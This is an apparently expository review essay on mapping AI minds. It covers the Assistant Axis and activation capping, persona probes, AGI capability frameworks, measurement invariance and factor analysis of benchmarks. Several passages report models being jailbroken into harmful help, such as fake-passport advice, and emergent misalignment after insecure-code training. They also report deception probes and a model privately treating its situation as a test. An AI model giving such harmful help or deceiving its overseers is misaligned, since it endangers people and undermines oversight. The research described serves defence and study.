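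Researchers name a persona vector before they find its direction, rather than afterwards as with a principal component. Starting with names can produce too many axes. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted eight persona vectors from each of several models and estimated how many independent directions they span. The estimate would be 8 if all the directions mattered equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominated. The estimates ranged from 1.85 to 3.74, so a map with eight axes for those personas would record some of the same differences several times.

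### Whether three models share a map

Activations from different models are not directly comparable, because the 500th number in Llama's activations has no connection with the 500th in Gemma's. Lu and colleagues therefore listed, for each component, how closely each role's average activation aligned with it, and then correlated the lists from different models.

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Correlation between models |
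|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | role-playing to assistant-like | role-playing to assistant-like | role-playing to assistant-like | above 0.92 for every pair |
| Second | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
| Third | solitary to relational | empathetic to blunt | passionate to robotic | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma |

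Lu and colleagues chose the names by looking at the roles at each end of a component, and they put question marks after all three names for the third component. The first axis could belong to a common map of these models, but the third could not, since a high score on it would mean "relational" for Gemma and "robotic" for Llama.

The agreement on the first component fits the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) that capable networks are converging on similar internal representations because they all model the same world. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether two networks represent the same items as most alike, a comparison that works even when the raw activations have nothing in common. The role lists are the same kind of evidence on a smaller scale.

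But the three models could also agree because they learned from much of the same public text, their developers trained them to be much the same assistant, and Lu and colleagues gave them identical roles and questions. None of the three is a reasoning model, and none was among the strongest models of its time. A harder test would use a model that learned from quite different text.

Lu and colleagues checked whether the first axis comes from post-training. They fed Gemma's role-play answers to the version of Gemma from before post-training and found nearly the same components, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the first three. This is limited evidence that the axis predates post-training, because the earlier version was processing text that the post-trained version had generated. A bard's answers are worded differently from a consultant's, and any competent language model would distinguish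 them.

Their other experiment avoids that problem. They pushed the activations of two text-trained models towards the assistant end of the axis while the models continued phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often a spiritual purpose. So text training probably supplies a helpful human type that post-training turns into an AI assistant.

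### Forecasting harmful answers from position

If the axis measures something relevant to behavior, a model's position on it should predict how the model will respond to a harmful request. Lu and colleagues had the model answer ten harmless questions in each of the 275 roles, each question opening a new conversation, and recorded its position on the axis during that first answer. They followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and counted how often the model helped.

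The further a model was from the assistant's end, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line forecast accounts for, so position accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Each rate is taken over 440 requests, which averages out much of the chance variation, so position would account for less of the variation in single answers.

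The forecast is fair in that the mapmakers measured the position before the model saw any harmful request. But the openings used the same 275 roles that had gone into building the map, which makes it less fair. Someone who knew only the model's role, such as saboteur or teacher, would probably also predict its behavior fairly well, and the axis needs to predict it better than that to be useful.

Openings at the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, which is a stronger result than the correlation suggests. Openings far from that end led to both harmful and harmless answers. A developer could reasonably be reassured by a position near the assistant and look more closely at positions far from it.

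### Forecasting position from the user's messages

In a separate set of experiments, Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis. They had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with up to 15 turns each. All three models stayed close to the assistant's end during coding and writing help. They drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

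Lu and colleagues then used numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the model's next answer. The summaries accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the assistant. Messages that disclosed distress, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience, were followed by answers further away.

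These forecasts predict where a model will be on the map, but do not by themselves predict how it will behave there. The summaries accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous answer, and Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. They acknowledge that the latest message also reflects the conversation that led up to it. Inserting the same message into many different conversations would separate its influence from that of the earlier conversation.

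One of the researchers' examples suggests that a conversation's history affects a model's behaviour in a way the axis does not record. The researchers told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it moved away from the assistant's end of the axis and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's range. But when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. Without a role to play, the three models had given harmful answers to such questions less than 5 per cent of the time.

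### Holding a model in place

Forecasts alone can't show that position affects conduct, since both might depend on the role. Lu and colleagues therefore intervened with a method they call activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. At chosen layers, it replaces the activations *h* as follows:

new *h* = *h* − *v* · min(*h·v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, *h·v* is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, with *h* = (1, 3), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 5. The position is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 below *τ*. The formula changes only the part of *h* that lies along the axis, in this case by adding 2*v*, or (1.2, 1.6). The new activations are (2.2, 4.6), and the new position is 1.32 + 3.68 = 5. If the position had been 6, the minimum in the formula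 would have been 0 and the activations would have stayed the same.

Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the assistant's average position and applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules), all of which assigned the model a harmful character. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

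This reduction is large, but the jailbreaks had succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent cut still leaves success rates of 26 to 35 per cent. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the effect might be smaller on new jailbreaks. They tested the chosen setting on a few longer conversations. In one, Llama's replies had gradually come to endorse a simulated user's despair. With capping, its replies acknowledged the signs of distress and suggested talking to other people.

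The intervention nearly meets the requirements of Woodward's theory of causation, but we can't be sure that it changes only how assistant-like the model is. It also changes any other tendency that partly shares the direction. If a general tendency to refuse requests lay along the axis, capping could reduce harm by producing more refusals. Lu and colleagues have some evidence against that. When they pushed models steadily towards the assistant, most of the answers that became harmless were not refusals. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested a boycott instead of sabotage.

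Pushing the model's activations away from the assistant also supports the axis's name. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo.

A push along almost any direction also changes a model's position on the axis a little, just as walking north-east takes a person partly north. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies a similar axis between the assistant and other personas, corrects for this. It measures how far pushes along random directions move the model, given their angles to the axis, and uses that as the baseline for judging a particular feature. A similar control would make the capping results easier to interpret.

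### Angels and demons

The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the model gives harmful answers more often as a demon. Distance from the assistant therefore can't fully explain harm. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, and that the character that replaces it determines whether they appear. This also explains why openings far from the assistant led to mixed results.

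A map could add an axis for the particular behaviour at issue. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) started with eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. The first principal component separated the two groups cleanly, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked the personas to differ in honesty. The more useful test was whether the components help detect deception in new material.

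Mahadik and Skapars tested this with probes, simple classifiers that detect a behaviour from a model's activations. A probe trained on one collection of deceptive answers often fails on another because it has learned quirks of the first. They gave their probes only three numbers per answer, its positions on the first three persona components. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred from one to the other better than probes given the full activations. Some did worse on the dataset they were trained on, as we would expect if they could no longer use its quirks. The results for flattery were similar.

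This is a proper held-out test, and the map helped. But the test used two small Llama models, and the probes detected deception in answers the models had already written rather than forecasting it. The datasets on flattery also fell into two clusters. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect real differences between personas inside the model or result from how they built the axis.

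### A different cast of roles

The choice of roles also affects which component comes first. Suppose that on one list, likeness to the assistant has a variance of 9 and social importance a variance of 4. Likeness to the assistant will be the first component. If the researcher replaces the ghosts and bards with parents and presidents, the variances might become 2 and 12, and social importance will be the first component even though the model is the same.

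In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Lu and colleagues' 240 questions with a different list of roles. Their 75 roles covered five social scales, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The first component matched social scale, with a cosine of at least 0.96 in all four models they studied. One of the four was Qwen 3 32B, whose first component on Lu and colleagues' list had been likeness to the assistant. In the two smaller models, the scale axis had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues had found the default assistant at the extreme of their first component, but here it was nearest to the third or fourth of the five levels.

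Both axes can be real. When Qin and colleagues had two of their models process identical text under each role, so that differences in wording could not produce the result, the roles still came out in nearly the right order along the scale axis. Pushing a small Llama model along that axis raised the average scale of its answers from 2.0 to 3.2 out of 5, on 12 prompts that left room for a local answer. The second component that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama, from collective to individual, may be related to the scale axis. But the list of roles decides which axis comes first. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used another set of personas and found a first component that runs from refusal to frustration and a third from emoji to capital letters.

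Qin and colleagues also show that a shared axis may allow only limited comparisons between models. Average positions for the five levels run from 0.5 to 23.3 in their smaller Qwen model and from −0.9 to 3.3 in the smaller Llama. The levels fall in the same order in both models, but a position of 3 is near the bottom of the Qwen scale and near the top of the Llama scale. As with the maps drawn by judgement, a distance on one model's axis does not correspond to a fixed distance on another's.

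### One model in 31 languages

The Assistant Axis varies even within a single model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions. Their English axis closely replicated the published one despite the much smaller sample. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, compared with 0.969 between two of their own English runs.

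The axes for the other languages pointed in different directions, with cosines to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, or angles of about 24 to 68 degrees. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise doesn't explain the Swahili result. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.62, although a Chinese company developed the model. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no person had checked, so some of the differences could come from the translated prompts.

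Yoo and colleagues measured where the ordinary assistant sits on the English axis when it speaks each language. It was above the capping threshold only in English. A developer who used the English capping setting for every language would alter the model's normal answers in the other 30 languages, most strongly in those with little text on the web.

Yoo and colleagues also repeated the causal test with new jailbreaks in nine languages. Pushing the model towards the assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent. Pushing it away raised the rate, by 2.1 percentage points more with the language's own axis than with the English one. That difference is small given how far apart the axes can be, so most of the effect may come from what they have in common.

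Angles and straight pushes may be the wrong tools. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of about 2,000 personas in three models, argues that these personas lie on a curved surface within the space of activations. A straight line between two distant cities passes through the Earth's interior, and in the same way, the point halfway between two personas might correspond to no character the model can play. Lu and colleagues themselves think a single straight direction probably misses part of what defines the assistant.

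### States of a model or kinds of mind

The whale on Lu and colleagues' map is Llama playing a whale, so its position shows how a language model portrays an animal. It doesn't show how an animal's mind compares with a machine's, which is the subject of Karpathy's and Sloman's maps. The axis can't rank AI systems either. Each model's axis is defined relative to that model's own assistant, so every assistant lands near the same end of its own map, however different the assistants are. Gemma's is closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic.

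Whether a map of personas is also a map of minds depends on what we count as a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have a language model's mental states, supposing it has any. They favour three candidates. One is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The other two involve the persona, either within one conversation or across the whole model. If the virtual instance is the mind, the points on Lu and colleagues' map are states that one mind can pass through. If what counts as a mind also depends on the persona, a point comes closer to representing a mind, and when a model drifts far enough, one mind might be replacing another.

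Their argument for the virtual instance also applies to Qwen and the fake passport. A language model stores information about every earlier piece of text in a conversation and uses it to predict each new piece. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st piece uses 64,000 links to earlier pieces, and each link carries 128 numbers. A position on an axis is a single number, so it leaves out nearly all of this information.

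The shape of a persona map may also stay much the same when training changes a model's character. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and measured how many directions account for the variation among personas. Averaged over all layers, the two models differed on this measure by about half a percentage point. The measure would not have changed if the training had moved every persona the same distance in a harmful direction. A developer would therefore need to track where the personas are as well as how they spread out.

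### How far researchers can trace the mechanism

Lu and colleagues show that changing a model's position changes what it does, but they don't show which computations inside the model set that position, or how later layers turn it into a refusal or a claim to come from São Paulo. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, once aimed to explain whole models in that kind of detail. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Assistant Axis*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from that aim because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

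Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that draw on them, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model writes a description of some activations, a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

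A tool like this could test whether an axis is named accurately. Researchers could push a model along the Assistant Axis and see whether the descriptions change from a helpful adviser to a storyteller, or include something unexpected, such as formality. The tool is trained for reconstruction, not truth, so its descriptions can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and a test of an axis would need the same checks.

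Some researchers still look for mechanisms inside models. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the units of a network, even in models with trillions of settings. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes much of the evidence for this to flaws in early networks and weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the design of one well-known image network raised the share of easily understood neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

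Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could look for the neurons that move a model along the Assistant Axis and switch them off one at a time. They could then find out whether a single mechanism keeps the model in character or the axis is an average over many separate habits that the model happened to learn together during post-training.

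## Whether axes can be borrowed from human psychology

Psychologists have spent more than a century studying how human abilities differ and building tests for them, so a mapmaker who needs axes could borrow theirs. Zhou and colleagues took many of their 18 scales from that work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for borrowing in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They treat a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people as a historic milestone, and they point out that decades of experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models have refined our theories of human thinking. Axes from those theories start with more support than axes invented for AI.

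### Ten human faculties

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties and two, problem solving and social cognition, that combine the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | An ability to test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sensory information | Counting the objects in a scene |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Choosing fitting words |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions |
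| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to act when a cue appears |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Suppressing a habitual response |
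| Problem solving | Overcoming obstacles | Applying a pattern to a new problem |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information | Working out what someone else believes |

Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with several tasks that isolate particular abilities and vary in format and difficulty. The questions would stay private so that no system can train on them, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's position on a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the resulting profiles with invented systems and report no scores for real ones. They also find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

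They write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system just above the median on each would outperform less than half of the sample on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would outperform only about one person in 1,024 on all ten. The true share is larger because human abilities tend to rise and fall together.

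Burnell and colleagues concede that "some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant" to AI, and expect to find "cognitive processes in these artificial systems that humans do not possess". Their list already allows for some differences. Under perception, it has a separate entry for text, because a language model receives text directly while people take it in through their eyes or fingertips. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division describes mechanisms of the human brain, and their framework covers what a system can do rather than how it does it.

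### A definition built on human test scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, follow one theory of human ability much more closely, taking their axes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from factor analysis of many collections of test scores. If people who know many words also tend to know a lot of history, but reaction times predict neither well, factor analysis would account for this with one ability for knowledge and another for speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory's three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

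Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, leaving out physical ones such as touch and motor skill. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
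| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The total also depends on how they divided the domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a version of the theory in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains. If the two were combined into one of nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57. A total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with 90 points but none for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

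Burnell and colleagues object that existing benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues give metacognition no domain of its own, and they give working out what other people believe only 2 points, within reasoning. They give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it partly depends on hardware and networks. Starting from human psychology evidently still leaves many choices about which axes to include and how to weight them.

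The objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) could apply to either list. A test's record with people, however good, can't show that an adapted version measures the same property in a machine. It also can't show how to weight the domains, or whether two systems with different tools and prompts took the test under comparable conditions.

### Measurement invariance

A test compares two groups fairly only if the same ability produces the same answers in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state it as follows:

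*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the set of answers, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group, and *F* gives the probabilities of the possible answers. Once we know a subject's ability, also knowing whether the subject is a person or a language model should not help us predict its answers better.

To check this, researchers often assume that the score on each question *i* depends on the ability in a straight line:

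*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

The baseline is *α*, the noise is *ε*, and the loading, *λ*, is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Suppose *λ* is 2 in both groups, but *α* is 10 for people and 14 for language models. Ignoring noise, a score of 20 means an ability of 5 in a person and 3 in a model. We can't compare their scores directly, but a rise of 4 points still means a gain of 2 in either. Psychologists call this weaker condition, which requires only equal loadings, metric invariance. If the loadings differ too, we can't compare gains either. In Burden's example of a dog taking a written intelligence test, the loading is zero, because a clever dog and a dull one would both score zero.

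### A memory test that measures two things

In the digit span test, a person hears a series of digits and repeats them. People manage seven on average, or five if they have to say them backwards. The digits are gone once the tester has spoken them, so the score depends on how many the person can hold in mind.

A language model receives the digits as text that it can still read while it answers. Suppose a tester keeps lengthening the list until the subject fails. Ana reaches 6 digits and Ben reaches 8, so Ben has better recall. Model A can handle 8,000 pieces of text at once and model B can handle 128,000, and both copy perfectly. If each digit and its comma take up two pieces, and both the list and the answer have to fit, A reaches about 2,000 digits and B about 32,000. B's lead comes entirely from its higher limit, so if its developer cut that limit to 8,000, B's memory score would fall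 to A's level even though nothing else about the model had changed.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models and found that they copied even 50 digits, the longest list tried, almost perfectly. Most of the models managed only 11 to 20 digits backwards, so reversing the list tests something besides input length. De Langis and colleagues conclude that language models generally have stronger memory than people, but they call the comparison "inherently flawed".

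The n-back test, in which the subject says whether each letter matches the one *n* places earlier, has a similar problem. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examined how 15 models perform this task. One attention head, a component that looks up earlier parts of the text, usually contributed more to performing the task than any other head.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on information that never appears in the text. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was a particular number. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks a number each time, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to about 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they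 almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.09, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the match was probably luck.

Models do much better when they can write things down. In another task, they had to track four secret numbers through shuffles and removals. Most models that answered directly failed nearly every time, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150 trials.

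It is hard to know what a working memory axis should measure in language models. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory with text. They treat a long input as working memory that developers use to make up for the lack of long-term storage. Huang and colleagues argue that looking things up in the input is not working memory. Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time, so the same ability could count simply as memory on their map.

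### Comparing answers from people and models

Much of the evidence on invariance comes from personality questionnaires, which are about dispositions rather than abilities. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a 300-item questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Agreeing with some items, such as "I worry about things", raises the score for a trait such as neuroticism, while agreeing with others, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it.

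Suppose someone answers these two items with 5 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference between the answers is 2, which indicates a strong trait. Their average is 3, the midpoint, which indicates no bias towards agreeing. A model that answers 4 to both scores 0 on the trait and has a bias of one point. Average answers to the two kinds of item correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 across people, depending on the trait, and at +0.61 to +0.81 across models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. The most capable models were less biased, but they still showed some bias.

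The models clustered near the midpoint on every trait. This is evidence against the explanation that their traits may vary too little to show up because developers train most chatbots to be much the same pleasant assistant. If that were the reason, the models should share a marked profile, such as high agreeableness.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which factor analysis of models' answers failed to recover the five traits that these questionnaires measure in people. It also cites findings that scores shift by 5 to 20 per cent when researchers translate an item into another language. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes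 pointed in the opposite direction.

The weakest form of invariance, in which the same items group together in both populations, holds more often. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) often found it when models imitated particular people, although the researchers had to drop items for some models, most often one about openness. Matching groupings don't make the scores comparable. They are also weak evidence about the models' own traits, because a model that imitates people well should reproduce the patterns in their answers.

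For abilities, a simple check is whether people and models find the same questions hard. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though the degree of match varies widely between subjects and tests. Kelly and colleagues found that the order was largely reversed on their easy questions, perhaps partly because of how they selected those questions. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt about whether human ability axes apply to models, since people and models could find the same questions hard for different reasons.

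A fuller check requires a population of AI systems to compare with the population of people, and Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as one. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from a few originals. A researcher could treat each model as an individual, or treat one model playing many characters as a population, and the two choices might produce different factor loadings.

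### What a comparison with people is good for

Burnell and colleagues can reply that none of this matters if the aim is only to compare AI with human work. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system tracks patients' medicines as well as a nurse does. The hospital can give both the same records, questions and tools, and count their mistakes. The result is useful even if the system works nothing like a nurse's memory.

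This reply is sound, but of a map's four jobs it defends only measurement, not prediction or explanation. Someone who can repeat ten digits will probably do well on other memory tests, because in people those scores tend to go together. But a model that can repeat fifty digits may still be unable to keep a secret number in mind. Sühr and colleagues argue more generally that a gap between people and a model on one task may not hold on another.

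Burnell and colleagues go further than the reply allows. They suggest that tests of cognitive faculties can help explain a model's failures, and they expect a system with a significant weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But they acknowledge that these links still need empirical work, and that companies must also test a system on the job it will do. Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious, and say their own score does not directly predict automation.

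Some researchers have proposed starting points other than human psychology. In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues call for tests that measure the same thing more consistently across animals, people and machines, and for comparisons that don't use humans as the standard. They contrast a map by Shanahan, which covers many kinds of mind but includes no measurements, with precise test results for only three groups of apes. Sühr and colleagues propose developing tests specifically for AI, starting from how models differ from one another. Anxiety might not be a meaningful dimension for a language model, and some of the most important dimensions might have no human counterpart.

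## Whether statistics can find the axes

Sühr and colleagues propose starting from how AI models differ from one another. Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study how people differ. The method grew out of the work of Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones. He suggested that a single hidden ability, general intelligence or *g*, lay behind all the scores. Researchers now apply factor analysis to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A mapmaker who uses it doesn't have to choose the axes beforehand.

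### Loadings, factors and error

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* lists one subject's scores on the tests, *f* lists its levels on a smaller number of factors, and *e* is the part of each score specific to that test, including measurement error. *L* is a table of loadings, one for each test on each factor. The analyst sees only the scores and looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations between tests. If there is one factor and all scores are on a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

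With two or more factors, different loadings can reproduce the same correlations. The table describes four invented tests in two ways.

| Test | Number skill | Word skill | General ability | Numbers over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Geometry | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Comprehension | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Vocabulary | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For algebra and comprehension, number skill and word skill give 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, while general ability and a leaning towards numbers give 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30. The two pairs of factors also give the same values for the other five correlations. One analyst could therefore report that the people tested have two separate skills, and another that they have a general ability and a leaning towards numbers,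 and more scores on these tests would not show which description is right.

The second pair of factors is the first pair with the axes turned by about 37 degrees and one reversed. Since *Lf* = (*LQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*f*) for any rotation *Q*, turning the factors and loadings together leaves every predicted score unchanged. Analysts therefore choose a rotation by convention. They usually prefer one that gives each test a high loading on few factors, because such factors are easier to name.

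By convention, the first principal component must capture as much variance as possible. If all the tests correlate positively, that component always gives every test a positive weight, so finding it adds nothing to the finding that the tests correlate. Kearns also points out that principal components leave out the error term, so a quirk of one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, affects the axes.

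Rotation is a problem for explanation but hardly for prediction, since both descriptions of the four tests predict the same score on a test the subject missed.

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. Looser rules keep more factors, which accounts for some of the disagreement about language models.

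### Three factors, one factor, eight factors

The first factor analysis of language models produced three axes. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Together they accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which a single ranking would not show.

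The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. The factors' names are also questionable. The factor named "reasoning" had its highest loadings on a test of truthfulness and a test of social bias, and low loadings on two tests of deduction. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the truthfulness and bias tests require a language model to work out an answer instead of relying on what it has stored. That may be right, but someone who saw only the loadings might have named the factor "caution".

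Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reached a different answer with a much larger sample. As Kearns recounts, they took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates. They expected to find the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but dividing the tests among those abilities did not give an acceptable fit. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. This is direct evidence against using the human list of broad abilities, at least for these language models and tests.

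Later studies with strict rules have also found one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. For the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, parallel analysis kept one factor, and the first principal component captured 79 per cent of the variance.

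Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks. They used more varied tasks and a looser rule for keeping factors, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Their axes were stable when they left out 30 per cent of the models, turning by less than 14 degrees. But principal component analysis of the same scores gave different axes, except for the strongest one.

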